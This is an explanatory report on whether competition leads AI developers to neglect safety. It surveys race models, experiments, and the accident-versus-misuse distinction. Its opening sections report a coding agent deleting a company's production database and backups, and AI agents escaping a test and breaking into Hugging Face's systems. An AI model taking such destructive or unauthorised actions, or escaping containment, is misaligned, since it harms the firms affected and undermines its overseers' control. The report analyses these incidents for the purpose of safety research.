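# Neglect of safety in AI development, and how to divide effort between preventing accidents and preventing misuse

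## Accidents, misuse and what counts as attention to safety

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build and release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They also work to keep those systems from causing harm, which takes money, staff and computers that could otherwise go into the next product. One question is whether competition reduces safety work enough to make accidents more likely. Another is how a developer should divide its safety work between preventing accidents and preventing misuse. The questions are connected because a company in a hurry may cut back on one kind of protection but not the other.

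An accident is harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended. In one accident on April 24, 2026, a coding agent (a program that uses an AI model to write code and act on a computer) deleted the entire production database and the backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental companies then had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

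Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. A common form is fraud, such as a phone call in which a generated voice imitates a relative and asks for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes scams and similar crimes as well documented but notes that systematic data on their number and severity are scarce.

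Intent distinguishes misuse from accidents, whatever the event looks like. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in resembled a crime, but it was an accident.

### From competition to accidents

The claim that competition makes AI accidents more likely depends on three others: competition leads developers to give safety less attention, less attention leads to weaker safeguards, and weaker safeguards allow more accidents or worse ones. Each needs its own evidence, and the combined claim is less certain than any one of them. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each, given those before it, should be only about 51 percent sure of all three.

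Many experts assume that races between AI developers make unsafe releases more likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey whose participants revise their answers after seeing one another's) of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as races that raise the risk that developers "release unsafe and error-prone systems". This definition is not evidence that races have that effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more cautiously that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

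Pressure can also push developers towards caution. According to one comment in the Delphi study, they will want to avoid an AI counterpart to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, because the public and regulators would turn on them. In race models, which are mathematical models of competitors who choose between speed and safety, individually sensible choices can leave everyone less safe, but the result depends on who competes with whom. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several firms compete to sell products built on it. Competition among the sellers generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value that its safety work creates for the sellers. The model has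 only one provider, so it does not show the effect of a race between providers, which is the race at issue here.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that when it does, it does so through particular channels, such as evaluation, safety margins and the timing of releases. Researchers have to establish these effects in the setting they are studying.

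Attention to safety is an input, so a change in attention doesn't by itself show that safeguards have become stronger or weaker. A developer can double its safety staff and still become less safe if its models gain dangerous abilities faster than the staff can contain them. It can also spend less and keep the same protection by using a cheaper technique. Evidence that safeguards have weakened has to come from the safeguards themselves, such as tests that the developer skipped or agents that it let run without a monitor.

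Weaker safeguards may not lead to accidents for a long time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, explains that safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards, which are conditions of a system that can lead to harm but have not yet done so. A missing safeguard is a hazard, and it can go unfixed for years without causing harm. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers had openly documented erosion of the O-ring seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights. Barkett and colleagues describe how NASA came to treat each safe return as evidence that the seals were good enough. A short record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that safeguards are sound.

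A rise in accidents is also hard to interpret. It may come from neglect, or from more people giving more capable agents more to do. Competition can cause accidents without any cut to the safety budget, by pushing people to use AI where errors do great harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of military applications, where the stakes are extreme and rivalry could lead states to deploy AI despite the risks.

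### The five components of safety attention

Attention to safety consists of money, staff, computing power, time and authority. Computing power is listed separately because researchers need scarce chips for their experiments, and because a monitor that reads everything an agent does uses computing power for as long as the agent runs. Time mainly means the period between finishing a model and releasing it, when testers can find faults and engineers can still fix them. Authority is the power to delay or stop a release on safety grounds.

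A budget figure captures only part of the attention a developer pays to safety. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a crash in early 2018 in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. An auditor who looked only at spending would have missed the problem, because the company had paid for a working safety system.

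Barkett and colleagues find the same gap between knowledge and authority in older disasters. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in the cold, but the launch went ahead. During certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, managers at the American aviation regulator overruled their own engineers. In both cases, competent staff had raised the alarm. Barkett and colleagues argue that in AI companies, too, red teams (testers who attack a system to find its faults) may report their findings but have no power to change a decision, and that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster.

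That argument rests on limited evidence. The cases all ended in catastrophe, so they show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure, as the paper concedes. For AI companies, the argument relies partly on the public departures of safety researchers, which are much weaker evidence than an official inquiry with access to internal records. Still, the point about authority does not depend on how common such failures are, because one overruled warning is enough to make a large safety budget irrelevant to a given release.

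Reported safety spending can also mislead, because each company decides what to count as safety. The total can grow while safety receives a smaller share of spending. For example, if the safety budget doubles while the development budget quadruples, safety spending halves relative to development. A single total can also hide how spending is divided between accidents and misuse, so a company that spends heavily on filters against malicious users can appear well protected against its own agents' errors.

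### A rule for sorting the spending

Most safety measures can be classified with two tests. A measure helps to prevent accidents if it would still reduce harm in a world where nobody intended any. It protects against misuse if it would still reduce harm in a world where AI systems never did anything their users did not intend.

| Measure | Useful if no person meant harm? | Useful if systems did only what users intended? | Counts as |
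|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making a system act as its developer intends) | Yes | No | Accident prevention |
| Containment (limits on what a system can reach) | Yes | No | Accident prevention |
| Monitoring of the developer's own agents | Yes | No | Accident prevention |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | No | Yes | Misuse protection |
| Classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) | No | Yes | Misuse protection |
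| Account checks and access limits | No | Yes | Misuse protection |
| Security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) | Yes | Yes | Both |

The answers are approximate, since a refusal may occasionally save an innocent user from a dangerous recipe, for example. But they match well with how Shah and colleagues group Google DeepMind's measures. Against misuse, the plan lists training models to refuse requests, monitoring requests, restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and securing the weights against theft. Against misalignment (when a system pursues aims its developer did not intend), it lists improving oversight during training and, in case training fails, using controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

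The words "monitoring" and "access" appear in both the misuse and accident parts of that plan, so a budget can't be divided by label alone. Monitoring customers to find criminals counts as misuse protection, while monitoring whether the company's own agent is tampering with its test environment counts as accident prevention, even if the same engineers wrote both monitors.

Securing model weights helps prevent both accidents and misuse, because either a misaligned system or a thief might try to steal them. The DeepMind plan mentions a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it do so. Capability evaluations also serve both purposes, since they test whether a model could help an attacker and, in some cases, whether it could spread copies of itself. Spending on these two items should be counted separately, because any split between accidents and misuse, such as half and half, would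 be arbitrary.

The rule sorts spending by purpose, but work done for one purpose can affect the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with terrible aims. They hold that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and recommend robustness, external controls on the system and good governance to contain the risk. Their argument concerns future, generally intelligent systems. If they are right, a developer that puts all its safety effort into alignment may be raising the risk of misuse.

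### The dispute over the distinction

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour of machine learning systems, partly to move the discussion from speculation about superintelligence to practical engineering. By 2019 the division into accidents and misuse had become standard, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that it covers only the last step before the harm. People concerned with misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or access, while those concerned with accidents ask how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Both assume that changing one person's behaviour would have prevented the harm, which is often untrue. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

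They called this a structural perspective and offered it as a complement to the other two. Structural risk comes from incentives and competition among actors, and nobody can trace it to a single fault or malicious person. It can arise even when AI systems work as intended. For example, if AI helped states find one another's hidden nuclear missiles, fear of a first strike could start a war. Structure can also contribute to an ordinary accident, as at Uber, where a more careful engineer would have faced the same pressures. It is therefore better understood as a possible cause of accidents and misuse than as a separate third category, and whether competition causes accidents is a structural question about accidents.

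*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), a post by an AI researcher on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the distinction harmful. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) Krueger considers the large majority of that risk structural, like climate change. He argues that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, which excuses developers who should have known better. He also objects that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and the main problem is that people will accept some danger to everyone for a large gain to themselves. He later added that he objects mainly to pairing the two words as if they covered everything.

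In a reply to Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind plan, thought that "accident" assigns blame well enough for products. People speak of the 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" can sound as if no one in particular had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. In another reply, Rob Bensinger defended the contrast between outcomes that developers intended and those they did not. He counted it as an accident if a would-be dictator loses control of his own AI, because what the dictator wanted no longer affects what happens. Steven Byrnes also kept the contrast of intentions, chiefly because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe must be about bad people. But he agreed that accident and misuse are "not a good dichotomy" for existential risk, because neither word fits if two countries fight a war with AI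 and humanity dies in the crossfire.

A commenter called zeshen made the argument most relevant to budgets, comparing AI with guns. In zeshen's view, better safety protocols reduce accidental shootings, such as those where someone mistakes a real gun for a stage prop, while school shootings call for laws and security, and wars call for diplomacy. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns and that the distinction between accidents and misuse helps only in very limited contexts. Dividing a developer's safety budget is arguably one of those contexts, because screening customers does not stop an AI agent from deleting a database. His objection is stronger against the idea that a developer who has funded both kinds of work has dealt with the whole risk.

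Google DeepMind's plan of 2025, which has Dafoe as well as Shah among its authors, keeps the idea of different remedies and drops the pair. Shah and colleagues distinguish four areas of risk:

- Misuse, in which a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing it, like an agent that overloads a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
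- Structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and systems, and which no change to a single one of them would have prevented.

According to the plan, these areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and leave gaps. For example, they do not cover a developer that intends harm, because misuse, as defined here, goes against the developer's wishes.

In the broad sense, accidents include both misalignment and mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, reserves "accident" for harm that occurs without any human or machine realising the consequences, which excludes misalignment. The broad sense is easier to apply because an observer can seldom tell what a system "knew". For example, the agent that wiped PocketOS's data afterwards produced a text saying it had violated its principles, but that text is poor evidence of what went on inside the model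 when it deleted the data.

The DeepMind plan sets mistakes aside on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, makes severe harm from them much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. The plan covers only harm on the scale of humanity, so this reasoning does not justify a company in neglecting smaller errors that affect its customers. The plan also excludes structural risks, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can hardly create with its own safety budget.

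## Theoretical models of why competing developers cut safety

Researchers use race models to work out how competition would affect a rational developer, because nobody can rerun the history of AI without competition to see whether developers would have been more careful. The researcher specifies what each competitor wants, what it knows and what it gives up for safety, then calculates what it will do. The calculation can show that an argument is valid and which assumptions it needs, but not whether real companies fit those assumptions. Nobody has measured the most important quantities in these models, so the percentages they produce are illustrative rather than predictive.

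### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, because no other team builds an AI.

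A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins and one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − d, because it has to make up the whole gap by dropping precautions. Winning in this way is worth just under s − d to the follower, since that is the probability that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

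s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore d/e, or complete safety if d is at least e. At that level, the follower has nothing to gain from cutting safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader were more careful and chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise above 80 percent. If enmity were 0.5 and the lead stayed the same, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 percent.

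That 40 percent is the best of several stable outcomes. If the follower drops all its precautions, the leader can win only with safety of 0.3 or less. At 0.3, neither team gains by changing its safety level, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent again. Armstrong and colleagues use the safer outcome, which is the more reasonable prediction because the follower gains nothing by dropping all its precautions, but their figures therefore tend to be optimistic.

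If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a lead of size d has density 2(1 − d), so small leads are the most common. The chance of disaster, averaged over all leads, is the integral of (1 − d/e) × 2(1 − d) from d = 0 to d = e, which equals e − e²/3. This is 2/3 when enmity, e, is 1, and 5/12, or about 42 percent, when it is 0.5.

At enmity of 0.1 it is only about 10 percent, so it depends heavily on how much developers mind losing compared with how much they mind a disaster. Losing to a competitor should matter far less to them than human extinction, so enmity should be low if that is the disaster. Enmity can be much higher for a smaller accident that mostly harms outsiders. Coming second may then hurt a company more than the accident would, which means enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. The pressure to cut corners may therefore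 be stronger for ordinary accidents than for the catastrophes the model was built to study.

### Rivals, information and luck

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens with more teams and with less information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
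|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous throughout this table. When capabilities are public, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the best two, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Adding teams reduces the danger only when capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With capabilities ranging from 0 to 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five then lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

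In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they are, because they can't tell whether they are in a close race. Armstrong and colleagues call knowledge of capabilities an information hazard, and suggest that teams might in some circumstances do better not to share it.

That advice depends on the rule that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. This is unrealistic because research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced the rule with a probability. In their model of two states, the chance that a state wins is 1/(1 + exp(−m × its score advantage)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A score advantage of 0.3 gives a 57 percent chance of winning when m is 1, and a 95 percent chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the formula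 approaches the rule that Armstrong and colleagues used.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, because dropping a precaution increases a state's chance of winning by more. Publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to drop precautions if they find they are close. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so openness about capabilities is usually safer than secrecy, which contradicts much of the earlier advice. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. By that description, a race to scale up a known type of model is more dangerous than a race to find a new one.

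It isn't obvious which column of the table fits AI. Companies publish test results, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. A developer can then cut safety to beat a rival that is further behind than it looks. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the American atomic bomb project as a precedent. Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. In their account, development took priority partly because the government didn't know how far Germany had got.

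Safety also depends on how a race unfolds over time. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always makes the race safer, because everyone chooses once and the gap is fixed. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), knowledge grows partly by chance, so a follower can catch up, and in each period a competitor decides whether to build now or wait until it understands the technology better. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dynamic model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A plausible reason is that a competitor who is far behind and dreads losing has little to lose by taking risks. If so, helping the most careful developer get far ahead would work only if its rivals could accept its victory.

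### When everyone would be better off with safety

The teams in these models calculate their best move, but developers may instead imitate whatever seems to have worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this imitation using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. In its main case, 100 developers meet in pairs and race over W rounds of development towards a large prize B, sharing a smaller market benefit b in each round.

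Safety precautions reduce a developer's payoff by c in each round. An unsafe developer avoids this loss and works v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, others may also discover its unsafe behaviour, and it then loses that round's benefit. Each developer's strategy is to be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move.

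When the prize is large and close, it outweighs everything else, and the main results follow from a short calculation. This calculation uses half the prize, divided by the number of rounds in a safe race, as its unit.

- Two safe developers earn 1 each.
- Two unsafe developers also share the prize, but they finish v times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − p, so each earns v(1 − p).
- When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, it takes the whole prize and earns 2v(1 − p), while the safe one earns nothing.

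Developers as a group do better with safety if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 1 − 1/v. But imitation favours the strategy with the higher total payoff against a safe opponent and an unsafe one. Safe play earns 1 against a safe opponent and 0 against an unsafe one, for a total of 1. Unsafe play earns 2v(1 − p) and v(1 − p) respectively, for a total of 3v(1 − p). Safety therefore prevails only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

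If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. At a risk of 60 percent, for example, an unsafe developer among safe ones earns 1.2 instead of 1, so unsafe behaviour spreads. Once everyone has adopted it, each developer earns 0.6.

In the upper part of this zone, where the risk is at least 67 percent, a developer whose rivals are all safe would lose by switching to unsafe work. Unsafe behaviour can still take over because safe developers do so badly against unsafe ones. The obstacle here is distrust more than temptation, so a credible way to check that rivals take precautions might be enough to keep all developers working safely. At lower risks, checking wouldn't be enough without a penalty for unsafe work.

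With five developers in each race, the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 94 percent. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins the prize.

Regulation that enforces safety raises developers' average payoff in the dilemma zone. At higher risks it changes nothing, because the danger to themselves already makes developers careful. At lower risks it reduces the average payoff. For example, at a risk of 20 percent, unsafe developers earn 1.2 each, and a rule that made them all safe would reduce this to 1. Han and colleagues call this lower range the innovation zone and warn against imposing rules without knowing which zone a race is in.

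The warning is weaker than it looks, because the measure counts only what developers earn. In an extension, a setback also harms the safe developers competing with the unsafe one, and the limits stay the same when the prize is close. But harm to people outside the race, which economists call an externality, is still not counted. If each setback also caused outsiders a loss equal to what a safe developer earns, skipping precautions would benefit society only at risks below 20 percent, instead of 33 percent. If that loss were nine times as large, the limit would be about 5 percent, so the innovation zone could almost disappear for a severe accident.

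The model also suggests why mild penalties may fail. In one set of calculations, the prize is 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 per round, while the market benefit is 4 per round. A developer caught being unsafe loses only its share of that round's 4 and can still win the 10,000, so even a 50 percent chance of detection in every round does little to deter it. An effective penalty has to put the prize at risk, for example by delaying the release of the finished system.

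Han and colleagues argue, by contrast, that when the prize is extremely distant, developers can be too cautious for their own good and policy should encourage risk-taking. With a market benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no detection, developers would earn more by all being unsafe at any risk of a setback below 50 percent, yet conditionally safe behaviour beats unsafe behaviour from 25 percent upwards. This result is fragile because the payoff table assumes that a conditionally safe developer never suffers a setback when it meets an unsafe one, even though it copies its rival and skips precautions in every round after the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, conditionally safe behaviour would prevail only above 50 percent, and developers would no longer be too cautious.

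A more recent model adds a developer that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses the model to interpret how people behaved in a laboratory version of the race. Under strong pressure to imitate success, the winning strategy depends on the maximum risk from unsafe work. Always being unsafe wins when that maximum is 10 percent, starting unsafe and then copying the rival wins at 60 percent, and conditional safety wins at 90 percent. At intermediate risk, a race can therefore start unsafely even among developers who would willingly match a rival's safe behaviour. However, the model fits the experiment best when the pressure to imitate success is very weak and random changes of strategy are frequent, so the participants' behaviour was evidently much noisier than these results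 would predict.

### Why cheaper safety can be spent on speed

Much technical research aims to reduce the safety overhead, the extra computing power or delay that a precaution adds. A lower overhead gives competing developers less reason to skip precautions, but a 2022 model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe shows how competition can cancel the benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little overhead and every company learns of it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

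The model starts from a curve that gives the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research raises the whole curve. For example, a company's system might have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a new technique might cut this to 10 percent at the same performance. The company can keep performance the same and accept the lower risk, or it can build a more powerful system that brings the risk back to 20 percent. If its rivals are building more powerful systems, it has a strong reason to do the same.

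People take more risk once an activity becomes safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. It usually offsets only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets. Modeling Cooperation argues that competition between developers can make it offset the entire benefit of a safety improvement. In some versions of the group's model, a safety breakthrough even raises the total risk, but only if it works equally well at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. The group considers this combination highly unlikely in practice.

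Cheaper safety does reduce risk when extra performance has become prohibitively expensive. A company at this limit can't trade the added safety for more performance, so its systems become safer. Oddly, this means small improvements help most with companies that care little about safety, since they have already pushed performance as far as it will go. A more careful company still has room to increase performance, and only a large improvement is sure to make its systems safer. The limit may also move if a safety technique inspires new ways to improve performance, in which case even a reckless company will use part of the gain to increase performance.

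How far this holds depends on the form of the race. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a more hopeful result when safety takes less away from performance. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k units instead of 1. By the same reasoning as before, the leader then chooses a safety level of d/(ke). With a lead (d) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6 and reduces the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 percent. The leader does not trade this gain for more performance, because performance in that model has no value beyond winning. In the model of Trager and his co-authors, a more capable system also earns more. Their more pessimistic model is the more realistic one on this point, since AI companies sell performance to customers. Research that reduces the performance lost to safety is still worth having, but its effect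 on accidents is more certain where something else, such as a rule or an agreement, limits how fast developers can go.

### The case that markets reward safety

All these models treat safety as a cost, but in ordinary markets it is also a selling point. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in 2019 that customers avoid dangerous products, that liability makes companies pay for the damage they do, and that a bad reputation loses them business. They also warned that competition to develop AI faster can weaken these incentives. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a reader objected that teams may need to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. For example, releasing an agent early doesn't make it more useful if it keeps deleting its users' files. Tsoy's result that competing sellers tend to invest heavily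 in safety also suggests that safety can help sell a product.

Customer demand and liability can both be added to the two-team race model, although Armstrong and colleagues include neither. Suppose first that customers' preference for safer systems wins back half the ground a team loses by taking precautions. A given level of safety then sets the team back half as much, so with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If customers' preference wins back 70 percent of the lost ground, the leader can be completely safe.

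Liability is just as powerful in theory if a team that causes a disaster must pay damages equal to the value of the prize. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower needs a safety level just below s − d. It would then win the prize with that probability and otherwise pay the damages, so overtaking is worthwhile only if its AI is more likely to work than not. With d = 0.3, the leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 before the follower gains by undercutting it. This reduces the chance of disaster from 70 percent to 20 percent.

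Each mechanism depends on conditions that hold for only some accidents. Customers can reward only what they can observe. A firm that loses its database, as PocketOS did, knows within minutes and can change its supplier, but it cannot see whether a developer contains its experimental agents properly. Hugging Face had no connection to the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so the preferences of OpenAI's customers had given it little protection.

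Liability covers harm to outsiders, provided that a court can establish who caused it and the company can pay. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages is no greater for an accident that would cost a hundred times the company's value than for one that would bankrupt it. After the worst accidents, there would be no courts to award damages. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes Matheny's argument that extinction risks are market failures, because an individual gains no perceptible benefit from paying to reduce them. A developer that held back would likewise bear the full cost itself, while everyone shared the benefit.

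Timing also limits these rewards. A good reputation brings repeat business, so it matters most to a company that expects to be selling to the same customers in ten years. It matters little in a race that developers expect to end soon with an overwhelming prize. Markets probably give developers good reason to prevent frequent, visible accidents that hurt paying customers. They give much less reason to prevent accidents that are rare, hidden or harmful to third parties.

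### Assumptions about the prize, and the absence of misuse

Not everyone agrees that the first developer would win an overwhelming prize. Rendall and colleagues report one view that the first state to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could take over the world, and another that espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, a developer that comes second loses little, and the race looks more like one for steady market income, in which speed matters far less. Rendall and colleagues believe that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American policy could provoke the race it is meant to win. Enmity and the size of the prize therefore depend partly on what governments and companies do and say, whereas most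 of the models take them as given.

The models also mostly leave out ways competitors could escape the pressure to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues mention in passing that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree to take more precautions than each would take alone. In their model, a merger helps because it removes a competitor and usually widens the leading team's lead. The models represent warnings poorly, too. In the two-team race, a single disaster ends the game, whereas real developers have small accidents first and can learn from them if they choose to.

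These models leave out people who want to do harm, which is their largest omission for deciding how to divide effort between accidents and misuse. In the models, disaster strikes because a developer took too few precautions in building its own system, not because someone stole the system or used it to commit a crime. They also represent safety as one number, which may stand for alignment, containment, testing or anything else, so they don't show how to split a safety budget. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, and that misuse and competitive deployment may have different causes and require different safeguards.

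If the number is read as protection against misuse, the two-team race gives the wrong answer about whose protection matters, because it counts only the winner's safety. A criminal can choose among all the systems on offer and will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. If four developers block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks half, the fifth largely determines how well the public is protected. The closest race model is an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's relative influence on that risk grows, because safety becomes a public good, and each competitor bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit. A leader with a comfortable margin can use it to take precautions that make the accident race safer, but those precautions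 don't protect against the misuse of another developer's model.

Competition may also weaken the two kinds of protection at different times. Testing a system for misaligned behaviour before release takes time, which developers in a race have little of. Account checks and classifiers operate mainly after release, and they use computing power and frustrate customers more than they slow the developer down. On that reasoning, a close race to build the next model would weaken accident prevention first, while competition for customers would put more pressure on misuse protection. This is a conjecture, because none of these models includes both kinds of competition and both kinds of protection.

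## Controlled experiments on racing, unauthorised actions and help to attackers

In race models, developers either calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well. Experiments with human players can test whether people facing a rival behave this way. Other experiments measure how often AI agents attempt harm that nobody asked for, and how much a model helps a person who might want to do harm. Researchers can change one condition and hold the others steady, which they can't do with case histories. But the settings are artificial, and the results depend heavily on the details of the setup.

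### People in simulated races

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe work moved a company forward one step, and unsafe work moved it one and a half. Unsafe work also earned more immediate points. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for safe work, and against an unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. Players could see each other's last choice, earnings, risk and progress.

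The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds and players didn't know which would be the last. The company that had got further won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe work, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen unsafe work in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

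The researchers registered in advance their predictions that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. People often chose unsafe work in every group, even at 90 percent. The researchers later added a 10 percent group, which differed more from the other two, but the risk level still had no statistically significant direct effect after the first round.

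The size of the prize may explain part of this. If both players are safe for nine rounds, each earns 9 points plus half the prize, or 59 in total. A player who chooses unsafe work just once, and whose rival doesn't respond, wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points, with a setback risk of only a ninth of the maximum. That is worth about 103 points on average in the 60 percent group and 99 in the 90 percent group, so a single unsafe choice is almost as tempting at the higher risk as at the lower. Unsafe work in every round is much less attractive, since against a safe rival it would earn about 49 points on average at 60 percent and 12 at 90 percent.

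The most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. When the race was level and a player's last choice had been safe, the odds that their next choice would be unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely than if the rival had chosen safely. This fits the models in which developers copy one another. It also suggests that precautions could spread if rivals could see them, although companies see far less of each other's safety work than these players saw of each other's moves.

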